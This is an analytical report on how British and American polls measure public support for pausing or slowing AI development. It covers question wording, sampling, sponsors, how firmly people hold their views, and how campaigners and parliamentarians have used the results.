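The research organisation Rethink Priorities also asked Americans about a pause in April 2023 and found less support than YouGov had. Its question, which was meant to be more neutral, mentioned that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly described the opposing view of others. One of YouGov's versions had instead put the number who signed at more than 1,000.

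| Answer | Rethink Priorities | YouGov, arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause | 51% | 60% |
| Oppose a pause | 25% | 21% |
| Neither | 24% (20% neutral, 4% don't know) | 19% |

Rethink Priorities thinks its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. A larger share of its respondents also took neither side, but that explains little of the difference. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 74% in YouGov's.

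The samples are another possible explanation. Rethink Priorities used answers from 2,444 people on Prolific, an online pool of paid study participants. It estimated national opinion with a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, race, income, education and party. The model could not correct for Prolific users being more comfortable with technology than other Americans of the same age and education.

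Two polls can differ widely even when their wording is nearly the same. Rethink Priorities also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes and 21% no. When Monmouth University asked a very similar question in January 2023, 55% were in favour and 41% against. This 15-point gap in support is larger than the nine-point gap between the two pause polls. Events may have contributed, because Monmouth's poll came before the release of GPT-4 and the open letter.

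The AIMS researchers also reused YouGov's question about the letter and found 69% support for a pause, compared with 61% in YouGov's April experiment. So the date and the sample can change a result by eight points or more even when the wording doesn't change in any important way. The nine-point gap between Rethink Priorities and YouGov is therefore weak evidence that the more neutral question lowered support. In both polls, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

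### Names and descriptions of AI

The phrase "smarter-than-human AI" gives respondents a reason to worry, whereas "AI" may make them think of a chatbot. Many respondents are unfamiliar with the word "superintelligence" and have to guess how powerful such a system would be.

British adults' comfort with AI depends on the level of intelligence described in the question. In December 2023, YouGov found that they were most comfortable with AI less intelligent than the average person, but even then only 47% were comfortable and 38% were uncomfortable. A question about "smarter-than-human" AI will therefore probably draw more opposition than one about AI in general, whatever respondents think about the pace of development.

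How a question describes AI may matter more than the name it uses. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and just 9% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm. In Rethink Priorities' survey a few months later, 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have led people to imagine hostile machines. However, Rethink Priorities also let respondents choose between more degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so. That may be why only 19% of its respondents expected an even balance, compared with 46% of Monmouth's. The surveys differed in their descriptions, answer options and samples, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 39-point gap came from each.

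Changing the term used in a question sometimes makes little difference. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 American survey by Zhang and Dafoe that asked which applications used "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and found similar answers for all three terms. But that question was about facts, and people might still feel differently about a ban on robots than about a ban on AI.

People also seem to distinguish between terms that experts treat as similar in meaning. Respondents to the AIMS survey estimated when artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence would first exist, without being given definitions. The median answers were two, five and five years. Researchers often use "artificial general intelligence" for AI about as capable as a person, yet respondents expected it three years before human-level AI. To find out whether people would ban a particular kind of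 system, pollsters need to describe what it can do.

### Conditions and time limits

Support for a pause can depend on how long it would last, what would end it and who would impose it. The 2023 American polls were about a six-month pause. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked about a pause lasting until advanced AI is proven safe, which could be shorter than six months or never end.

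No experiment on time limits for a pause is available, but time limits can change how likely people think human extinction is. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. When YouGov set no time limit, 44% of Americans thought extinction was very or somewhat likely. YouGov also offered different answer options, so only the 13-point gap within Rethink Priorities' survey is a fair measure of the time limit's effect.

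The open letter asked laboratories to pause their work voluntarily. Rethink Priorities found that Democrats were more likely than other Americans to support an FDA-style regulator, but that support for a pause did not vary by party. It suggests this may be partly because the pause was voluntary. If so, some people who would oppose a law requiring a pause may support one when the question does not specify who would order it.

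A general proposal may also be more popular than a specific one. In a Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022, 82% of Americans supported government regulation of AI. Two months later, 55% in a Monmouth poll favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs. Some people who want regulation may not want a new agency, or may distrust the FDA, though the two polls also used different samples.

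### "Don't know", middle answers and question order

Many people have no settled view on AI, so their responses depend on which answers a poll offers. In its April 2026 survey, King's College London found that between a quarter and a third of the British public chose "don't know" on each of several general questions about AI. If a pollster leaves that answer out, those people have to pick a side or skip the question. The two YouGov polls of May 2026 suggest that about half of unsure Americans would then say AI is developing too fast.

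Offering a middle answer has a similar effect. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans in 2018 whether they supported developing AI, 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% didn't know. A journalist could accurately report either that only four in ten supported AI development or that 65% of those who took a side did.

Earlier questions can influence the answers to later ones by bringing a subject to mind. Suppose a pollster asks about deepfakes, job losses and extinction, and then asks whether AI development should pause. Some respondents will probably support a pause because they have just been thinking about dangers. If the earlier questions had been about cancer scans and new medicines, support might have been lower.

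The AIMS survey randomised the order of several groups of questions, including those on risks and on AI development, to limit the effect of question order. An earlier question can still influence an individual's answers, but because people see different orders, the overall percentages do not depend on one particular order. The survey also left questions about the moral treatment of AI until later, so that they would not affect the answers on safety. These steps do not measure how much order affects views on the pace of AI, and readers can judge the risk of such an effect only if the pollster publishes the whole questionnaire.

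### How to read a split-sample experiment

A split-sample experiment can separate the effect of wording from everything else, because the groups come from the same population and answer at the same time. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen people whether AI development should pause, and 60% say yes. Another 1,000 people in the same survey read the same question with "even if China continues" added, and 52% say yes. These numbers are invented. The margin of error on the eight-point difference is

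1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043

or about ±4 points. The added words therefore probably reduced support by somewhere between 4 and 12 points. Weighting would widen that range a little. With only 250 people in each group, the margin would be almost ±9 points, and the same result could be due to chance. To measure an effect with a margin of ±2 points, the pollster would need about 4,700 people in each group.

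The closest British example is Stone's late 2025 experiment. Mentioning reliance on American technology raised by ten percentage points the share of people who thought British AI was important, so naming a rival can change British answers. The question was about having British AI, so the experiment does not show how many people would accept a slowdown.

Other recent experiments have even less to do with the pace of development. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) describes a randomised test of messages about AI on 2,004 British adults. The test is more useful for planning a campaign than for interpreting a poll. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether reading about AI in human-like terms changes people's answers. Its questions cover responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and the overall effect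 on society, but not whether development should slow down.

A British pollster could fill this gap quite cheaply with one survey of 4,000 people. It could ask a random half whether AI development should pause or continue, and give the other half "slow down" as a third answer. The difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points before weighting.

### British results side by side

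| Question type | Poll and date | Sponsor | Wording, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | YouGov fieldwork, Nov–Dec 2025 (Stone) | Diffusion, with the Minderoo Foundation | Is the current pace of AI advances too fast, too slow or about right? | 65% too fast |
| Pause or continue | Public First, Sept 2026 (Irtafax) | POLITICO | AI is good enough, so pause to reduce risks; or continue, to gain significant benefits | 51% pause |
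| Pause or stop | Opinium, Sept 2026 (LBC) | LBC | Pause the most powerful systems until safeguards are stronger; or stop altogether | 37% pause, 18% stop |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | YouGov, Jan 2025 (ControlAI) | ControlAI | Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60% support |
| Superintelligence a good idea | Public First, 2024 (Dupont, Baron and colleagues) | Center for Data Innovation | Is trying to create AI significantly more intelligent than any human a good or bad idea? | 21% good, 51% bad |

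The table cannot show how much of the variation comes from wording, because the polls also differ in date, sample and answer options. Public First's 2024 survey came before that year's general election, while the September 2026 polls followed a summer of security breaches and public warnings. Comparing only the 60% who supported a ban in January 2025 with the 18% who wanted to stop in September 2026 might suggest that opposition to AI collapsed while the warnings increased.

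The 51% who thought superintelligence a bad idea and the 60% who supported ControlAI's ban are nine points apart. Similar American questions have produced differences of that size, so the gap may have nothing to do with wording. The 42 points between ControlAI's 60% and Opinium's 18% are much harder to explain by dates and samples, since the two questions covered different systems and offered different answer options.

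### Who pays for the question

Each kind of sponsor has an interest in the answers and can pursue that interest by choosing which questions to ask, even if the sample is unbiased. The results ControlAI published are mostly about support for restrictions and include little about the benefits respondents hoped for.

The Center for Data Innovation asked about a ban on all new AI research, which is far more than ControlAI proposes. Its parent organisation's press release then highlighted how unpopular that ban was, which is as selective as a campaign group quoting its highest figure.

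News organisations that commission polls need a result worth reporting, even if in principle they have no policy to promote. POLITICO asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, which gives a clear winner in each country. A question offering five degrees of slowdown would be more informative, but the result would be harder to put in a headline.

Philanthropic funding doesn't guarantee neutral research either. In the *UK AI Compass*, Diffusion names the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, as its partner and promises to show readers "which words land". Its question on pace was still fair.

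Results that do not suit the sponsor are some of the best evidence that a poll is honest. The Center for Data Innovation's survey found opposition to superintelligence, and the center published that result. The Tony Blair Institute wants the public to see the benefits of AI, yet it published a survey of more than 3,700 adults in which far more people saw AI as an economic risk than as an opportunity (Milmo, 2025, *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*). Rethink Priorities hoped its survey would inform advocacy on AI risk, but it used a more cautious question than YouGov and reported lower support for a pause.

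Despite these examples, sponsorship could still affect poll results. Measuring any effect would require sponsors with opposing aims to write their own questions on the same proposal, with each set put to a random half of the same sample. Until somebody does that, a poll's sponsor is a reason to read its questions closely, but not to dismiss its results.

News reports sometimes make the sponsor harder to notice. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* introduces ControlAI's results as coming from "a YouGov poll". YouGov did conduct the survey, but a reader might assume that it also decided what to ask.

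### What published tables reveal

Dreksler and colleagues advise readers to check a survey's detailed results instead of relying on the summary. In their example from the Office for National Statistics, 28% of British adults thought AI had more risks than benefits. On its own, that figure may make the public seem fairly relaxed. Adding that 14% thought the benefits were greater makes people seem twice as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The full results show that the largest group, 43%, thought the risks and benefits were equal.

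A good set of poll tables gives the exact question, every answer option, including "don't know", and the share who chose each one. It also gives the number of people in each group before and after weighting. Readers can then see how many people opposed a proposal, how strongly supporters favoured it, and whether a striking result for young people comes from only 80 respondents. Such tables would settle most of the doubts about ControlAI's poll.

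Sampling methods deserve as much attention as question wording. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 43% of 112 studies recruited people online without setting quotas or adjusting the results to match the population, and only 18% used random-probability samples. Most of the surveys in the database were academic, so a survey from a university does not necessarily have a representative sample.

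Even complete tables omit wordings that the sponsor considered and rejected, and they may omit text that respondents read before the first question. If the sponsor released tables for only some questions, readers also cannot tell what came before those questions or whether less convenient results remain unpublished.

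## How firmly people hold these views

British unease about AI had been growing for some time before the warnings of September 2026. There is less evidence that many people treat AI as a priority. When people talk about AI in their own words, they mention the speed of development less than jobs, fakes, unreliable answers and who profits.

### Whether the September warnings moved opinion

Two surveys from June 2026 repeat questions first asked in autumn 2023. For King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveyed 3,510 people aged 16 and over in Great Britain. ONS drew its sample at random from people who had answered its earlier surveys, and 40% responded.

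| Survey and answer | Autumn 2023 | In between | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's/Deltapoll: more risks than benefits | 48% | not stated | 52% |
| King's/Deltapoll: more benefits than risks | 38% | not stated | 34% |
| ONS: more risks than benefits | 26% | 25% (Aug 2024) | 38% |
| ONS: don't know whether risks or benefits are greater | 12% | 10% (Aug 2024) | 5% |
| ONS: disagree that AI will benefit them | 14% | 20% (Aug 2025) | 27% |
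| ONS: agree that AI will benefit them | 38% | not stated | 36% |

The four-point rise in the King's survey is barely larger than chance could produce. If the 2023 sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is about ±3 points before weighting. The 13-point rise that the ONS found between August 2024 and June 2026 is far too large to be sampling error.

The two surveys probably differ because ONS let people say that the risks and benefits are equal, and 43% did so in June 2026. In the King's survey, only 14% gave neither of the two main answers. If both samples held the same views, the King's wording shifted 14 points from the undecided to "more risks" and 21 points to "more benefits". So people in the middle lean somewhat towards the benefits when a pollster presses them, but hold neither view firmly.

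This may also explain why the ONS figure rose faster. Someone who leans slightly towards the risks can tell ONS that the risks and benefits are equal, and will count as worried only after becoming more certain. The large rise in the ONS survey and the small one in the King's survey could mean that people already inclined to worry have become surer, while the overall balance of opinion has changed little. This is a guess, as the two surveys also recruited people differently.

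ONS also changed the definition of AI that respondents read first. Since August 2024 it has added self-driving vehicles to the examples and a statement that AI can perform human tasks independently, both of which could make AI sound riskier. But the definition has not changed since August 2025, and the share who disagreed that AI would benefit them still rose by seven points over the next ten months, compared with six points over the almost two years before that.

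All these results predate the security breaches of summer 2026 and the September warnings. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, reports growing worry. Ipsos (2026), in a preview of its Global Trends survey, reports record British anxiety, though about technology in general rather than AI. Worry was already growing by June, so both findings would be expected even without the warnings. To show that the warnings caused a jump, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before them. It is safer to conclude that worry kept growing gradually, perhaps a little faster than before. The AP-NORC poll of late September also showed no sign of a jump in the share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast.

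Warnings can quickly change how people answer some survey questions. In 2023, senior figures in the field endorsed a statement that guarding against extinction from AI should be as high a priority as guarding against pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov had been asking about threats to human survival for six years, and its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) then reported a sudden rise in the number of people who saw AI as a top threat. Questions about top threats are especially sensitive to news, because a headline makes people think of one threat before the others. Answers to the ONS question about risks and benefits, by contrast, hardly changed between November 2023 and August 2024.

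### Mild and strong concern

Most people who worry about AI do so mildly. When YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults on 4 December 2025, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but only 29% were very concerned and 45% were somewhat concerned (the two figures don't add up to 75% because of rounding). People can be "somewhat concerned" about almost anything that might go wrong one day, so choosing that answer commits them to little.

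Stone found stronger feelings in the same weeks with a question about whether people were more concerned or excited about future advances in AI. Among British adults, 38% were much more concerned than excited and 31% somewhat more concerned, while only about 6% were much more excited.

Many people have mixed feelings about AI, or none. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 41% of people in the April 2026 survey by King's and Opinium were afraid of AI. In the same survey, 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, 39% disagreed, and the remaining 37% did neither. In the Deltapoll survey two months later, 29% felt positive about AI, compared with 51% for wind turbines and 63% for the NHS.

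Kate Devlin, who co-wrote the Deltapoll study, says that many people hold both favourable and unfavourable opinions of AI at once. They can sincerely give different answers to different pollsters, depending on whether the question brings the risks or the benefits to mind. This ambivalence would help explain why the form of a question matters so much in polls on pace.

People's own accounts suggest that opinion has moved little. In YouGov's December survey, half said their trust in AI had stayed the same over the past year, 24% said it had fallen and 20% said it had grown. Memories of past attitudes are unreliable, but the similar shares reporting a fall and a rise fit a slow drift in opinion better than a rapid change.

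### AI beside other issues

People can sincerely hold a view on an issue that matters little to them. Pollsters call an issue's importance relative to other issues its salience. Salience affects whether people vote on the issue or write to their MP about it.

The ONS asks people which issues facing the UK are important. In June 2026, 88% chose the cost of living, 78% the NHS and 70% the economy. Crime (61%), immigration (59%), employment (54%), climate change and the environment (53%) and housing (52%) followed. Neither AI nor technology is among the eight issues the bulletin names.

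Respondents could choose as many issues as they liked, and the eight percentages add up to 515%, so the average person chose at least five. An issue that many people cared about even moderately should therefore have scored well. But AI may be missing from the results because ONS did not include it as an option, so although the survey clearly shows which issues people care about most, it is weak evidence that they care little about AI.

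Stone thinks such lists understate AI's importance because people encounter it inside other issues, such as when employers use it to screen job applicants or hospitals use it to schedule appointments. The ONS results on employment offer some support for this. The share of adults who called employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026. In the latest survey, 47% of people aged 16 to 29 and 49% of those aged 30 to 49 thought AI could put their job at risk.

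But a weak labour market would also raise concern about employment, and ONS did not ask people why they chose employment. Even if AI caused much of the rise in concern, someone worried about losing a job to existing software may want retraining or a new employment law. Slower development of frontier models would not necessarily help them.

Stone goes further and claims that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map". Among people who voted Labour in 2024 and would do so again, 58% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 74% of those who had switched to Reform UK and 79% of those who had switched to the Greens. Stone concedes that AI is not the only cause of these losses, but the figures don't show that it is a cause at all. Distrust of the government could lead people both to leave Labour and to doubt that anyone can control AI. The ONS list includes several likelier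 reasons for switching, beginning with the cost of living.

The figures show that worry about AI is common among British voters moving left and among those moving right. In the United States, it has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried in 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives did. If British parties took opposing positions on the pace of AI, their supporters might become divided in the same way, and a national majority that now looks stable could shrink.

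### What people do

Many Britons use AI despite widespread concern about it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October 2026, reports that half of Britons use it every week. The government's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 adults at random addresses between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59% had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in the previous three months. This was the survey's first year, so there is no trend yet.

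Many users are cautious. In the Deltapoll survey, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used. In the ONS survey of the same month, only 33% said they had not knowingly used AI in the past year. If the two samples are alike, at least 9% of adults both use AI and limit their use of it, and the true figure is probably much higher. Generation Z were more likely than millennials or baby boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.

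The reasons people give have little to do with the pace of development. The most common were concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for working as they already do (22%). People who keep medical details out of a chatbot, for example, are protecting their own privacy.

In a Deltapoll survey, 70% of people said it would be hard or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Weekly use is therefore poor evidence of approval, especially among people whose employers expect it.

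In Opinium's September poll for LBC, almost one in four said they had cut back on AI or stopped using it because of the warnings, and the vast majority of these had only cut back. But more people than that were already limiting their use in June, so some of Opinium's respondents may have attributed an existing habit to the warnings.

Jack Stilgoe, another co-author of the Deltapoll study, says that technology companies often assume the people most familiar with a product will like it most, and that the findings contradict this. They do so only in part, since Stone found that people who had used AI tools were nearly three times as likely to be excited about AI as those who had not (31% against 11%). Both can be right, because familiarity may make people see more benefits without making them worry less. University graduates, for example, were more excited than people with few or no qualifications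 (25% against 15%), but 63% were still concerned.

### What people say in their own words

Interviews and group discussions let people raise what matters to them, whereas pollsters choose what a survey asks about. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold text conversations with 1,263 UK adults. The interviewer asked what they would want to say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies if they could speak to them, then asked up to 12 follow-up questions based on their answers. An AI tool then sorted the conversations into 14 themes.

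| Theme | Share of interviews |
|---|---|
| Everyday help and productivity | 53% |
| Misuse and online harms | 32% |
| Jobs and economic disruption | 31% |
| Regulation and corporate power | 27% |
| Safety and catastrophic risk | 26% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 18% |
| Environmental impact | 15% |
| Creative work and ownership | 10% |

The speed of development was not prominent enough to form one of the 14 themes, even though the opening question gave people an obvious chance to tell the companies to slow down. Some people did say something similar, such as a woman in the South East who wanted governments to encourage innovation but not "blind pushing ahead". The AI tool may have filed other such remarks under safety or regulation, so the lack of a separate theme does not mean that few people mentioned speed.

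YouGov makes clear that these conversations do not represent the country. The participants chose to talk to an AI about AI, which someone who dislikes the technology might well refuse to do. This could be one reason productivity came first.

YouGov also scores each theme for engagement. Creative work scored highest, at 7.9 out of 10, although only a tenth of participants raised it, so a small group can hold a view very firmly. Catastrophic risk came up 1,964 times, or about six times in each interview that included it, and YouGov infers that the people who raised it spent at least half of the conversation on it. However, the interviewer based its questions on earlier answers, so a single remark about extinction could lead to several more questions about it, and the number of mentions partly reflects those follow-up questions.

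Diffusion held five focus groups across the nations and regions of the UK. Stone reports that in every group people said, without prompting, that the gains from AI would go to those who are already rich. Asked who would benefit, a participant called Mira answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." In Diffusion's survey, 68% thought that the wealthiest households and corporations would benefit most. People probably hold this belief quite firmly, since they volunteered it in the focus groups and chose it from a list in the survey. But the belief is about who profits from AI, which slower development would not by itself change.

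The participants Stone quotes include two engineers, a policy adviser, a policy researcher and a civil servant in central government. People in such jobs are likely to have thought about AI far more than most, so their confident opinions are a poor guide to how firmly other people hold theirs. Other participants were less certain. Bryan, a retiree, was neither really concerned nor really excited, but "intrigued to see how it goes".

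A focus group records the views people arrive with and how they explain them. A citizens' jury tests those views harder. Its members, usually a few dozen people chosen to reflect the wider population, spend several days hearing from and questioning experts who disagree with one another, and then draw conclusions. Organisers can see which opinions survive by asking the same question before and after. This would be a demanding test of support for a pause, because jurors would hear about lost benefits and foreign rivals as well as risks. A change of mind would show that the first answer depended on what the person knew at the time, not that it was insincere.

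### Six mindsets

Stone used the Diffusion survey to sort the public into six "mindsets", groups of people with similar attitudes to AI. Yale University's long-running study of American opinion on climate change inspired the method.

| Mindset | Share of adults | Have used AI | Concerned | Want strong laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 81% | 27% | 69% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 83% | 46% | 74% |
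| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 82% | 81% | 94% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 44% | 62% | 73% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | not stated | 97% | 96% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 31% | 83% | 90% |

Support for strong laws varies much less between the mindsets than concern does. Even among Market Optimists, 69% preferred strong laws to trusting companies to innovate responsibly. A majority that includes both enthusiasts and alarmed people is less likely to disappear if one group changes its mind.

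Ratings of pace are more divided. Most Alarmed Populists (89%) and Pragmatic Sceptics (75%) thought AI was moving too fast, while 54% of Market Optimists thought the pace was about right. Stone presents the mindsets as better predictors of opinion than age or class, but on pace this is partly circular, because he used people's ratings of pace to form the groups.

In Britain, 65% of people said "too fast", and more than half of them came from outside the Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Sceptics, who together made up about 30 of those percentage points. Many people in the other four groups are less engaged. The largest group, the Disengaged Traditionalists, rarely think about AI, and fewer than a third have used it. Yet 43% of them were much more concerned than excited, about the same as the Pragmatic Sceptics (41%), most of whom use AI and many of whom have probably thought about it at length.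 People can express strong concern in a survey without having thought much about the subject, and the Disengaged Traditionalists may change their answers once AI affects them directly. They could become more or less concerned, since some will first be affected by AI through a quicker diagnosis and others through losing a job.

### Messages that lasted and messages that faded

Diffusion also tested five policy messages with a dial test, in which people continuously rated how persuasive each message was from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring messages named someone responsible, a concrete consequence and a remedy. Messages that offered a hopeful vision without saying who was responsible for it or how it would be delivered did well at first, but their appeal collapsed when people reflected on them, and opinion split along party lines.

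The contrast suggests that many people like optimistic talk about AI but soon stop believing it. If so, an optimistic advertising campaign would do fairly little to reduce British caution, but a specific promise might do more, such as shorter NHS waiting lists by a given date, with a minister accountable for the result.

The test is less informative about pace. Stone gives scores of 71 to 76 for messages about protecting copyright, investing in infrastructure and safeguarding workers, none of which requires AI companies to slow down. People also often give high scores to arguments they already accept, so a high score does not show that a message changed anyone's mind. In the American experiments of 2023, reading arguments about a six-month pause changed support for it by only about three points, which suggests that a short message rarely changes many answers, even when people find it persuasive.

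## How polls are used in policy debate

Campaigners and think tanks have used polls to argue for very different policies on AI, but there is little evidence that any of them changed a British government decision. Throughout 2025 and most of 2026, large majorities told pollsters they wanted stricter rules, while ministers put off legislating. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, called for international safeguards that November. He said his call was prompted by the government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and by conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

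### From ControlAI's poll to a bill

ControlAI gave its January 2025 poll exclusively to TIME magazine, which published the results on 6 February, days before political leaders and technology executives met in Paris to discuss AI. A statement by 16 lawmakers from both main parties accompanied the poll. Labour had promised new AI rules before the 2024 election, but Perrigo reported that it had repeatedly delayed a bill while trying to revive the economy. In January 2025, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that AI would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation. Miotti accused the government of sidelining its promises and said the public wanted it to keep them.

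The poll supports Miotti on one promise, since 74% of respondents wanted the institute to become a regulator. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because none of the published results shows whether people would still want the promise kept if they thought it would reduce growth, the government's main concern.

The lawmakers' statement doesn't mention public opinion. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the full text. The statement first cites the Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives who have warned of extinction, then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a call for the government to deliver its promised "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A lawmaker could sign this and still oppose the ban that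 60% of the poll's respondents supported.

The number of signatories has grown roughly eightfold. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) put it at over 100 that December, and lgonza counts 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 32 sit in devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster. The Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the Commons. Members of the Lords do not stand for election, so about half of the Westminster signatories do not need voters' support to keep their seats.

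ControlAI seems to have won most of these signatures through private meetings. According to a post by lgonza, about three staff held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after one. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list also sent over 10,000 emails, which produced perhaps five to ten signatures. These figures come largely from ControlAI, and the post argues for giving it more money. Its writers disclose a conflict of interest, as they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. The poll may still have helped by reassuring politicians that signing would not lose them votes, but only the signatories could confirm that.

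A signature is also weak evidence that someone wants AI in general to slow down. Luciana Berger, a Labour politician turned peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, said success would include both formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and serious investment in British AI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She complained that Britain was "being left behind" in AI development.

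The campaign's demands have since become stronger. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

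The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Without government support, the bill is unlikely to pass, because backbenchers' bills get little parliamentary time and, according to Pinsent Masons, very few become law. The 60% result is more relevant to this bill than to the original statement, but respondents were considering "smarter-than-human" AI, which might include less powerful systems than those the bill covers.

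### Experts and the public in parliamentary speeches

The opening speakers in two parliamentary debates on advanced AI relied on experts, not polls. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, introduced the first debate on 10 December 2025. He quoted the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and asked for an AI bill, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes debates. He said Britain had a "democratic mandate" to lead on safe AI but cited no survey to support this.

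The second debate, in the Lords on 29 January 2026, was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who proposed it, thanked ControlAI for its support and quoted Dario Amodei and the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He mentioned citizens only in passing, as part of an emerging coalition. Lord Strasburger cited a survey of AI researchers rather than the public, saying that in 2022 a majority of them had put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

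A researcher's warning is some evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, whereas a poll shows only that people think it is. Public support also doesn't answer other peers' objections to a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. Polls are more useful for deciding whether the public would accept the downsides of a policy, which hardly matters until the policy looks feasible.

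Some speakers appeal to public opinion. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Holmes called for a general AI bill on 4 June 2026 and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The surviving quotation includes no figure or survey question, so listeners could not tell whether these attitudes concerned facial recognition, welfare decisions or frontier models.

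### The Tony Blair Institute and the case for building trust

The Tony Blair Institute used its June 2025 poll with Ipsos to argue that the government should win people over to AI. In that poll, 39% of UK adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. Separately, 38% said a lack of trust in what AI produces was a barrier to using it. (The two similar figures are easy to confuse, but they answer different questions.)

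In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) call the gap between these attitudes and the government's plans "a serious problem". They argue that people who distrust AI will be slow to use it, so the country will lose some of the growth AI could bring. They advise ministers to talk about uses people care about, such as quicker medical appointments, and to publish evidence on whether AI improves public services, rather than ignore public opinion or pause the government's AI plans until opinion changes. They also recommend training, public events and stronger regulation.

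Gilbert and Zandermann's evidence that familiarity builds trust is suggestive. Among people who had never used AI, 56% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. But people who fear AI may avoid it. The researchers accept that trust and use each increase the other, and their statistical model adjusts for demographic differences. However, the model cannot show how much training a frightened person to use a chatbot would reduce their fear. If non-users mostly avoid AI because they already fear it, a training programme would change fewer minds than the 30-point gap suggests.

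The paper's headline findings also concern the use of AI, its economic effects and trust in it, not how fast companies should build more capable models. Building trust in AI tools could therefore increase adoption without changing people's views on the pace of development.

Two of the paper's historical examples assume that public caution was the mistake: the resistance to genetically modified food, and Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima disaster. A third example supports the opposite lesson. A Dutch court ruled against a system for detecting benefit fraud because it unlawfully combined people's data, so those who distrusted it had good reason to. Ministers cannot tell from the survey which of these cases advanced AI will resemble.

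In the Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025), Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, said the government needed to prove that AI "will work for them, not happen to them". This is compatible with regulating AI, and the institute wants the government to fill gaps in the law. In a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. A safety law like the one ControlAI wants might therefore also serve the Tony Blair Institute's aim. The two organisations disagree more about whether the government should hold back the most capable systems.

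### "Do it better"

Elena Simperl drew a third conclusion from King's College London's April 2026 survey, that people want the industry to "do it better" rather than slow down. Greenberg reports in *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* that Simperl wants systems that support learning, creativity and critical thinking, and that she says too few people in the industry are working seriously on them.

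Some of the survey's findings support her. More people said they would use AI in future (43%) than said they would not (26%). Of the university students who used AI for their studies, 89% had come across problems, most often factual errors. Such errors give people a reason to want better products.

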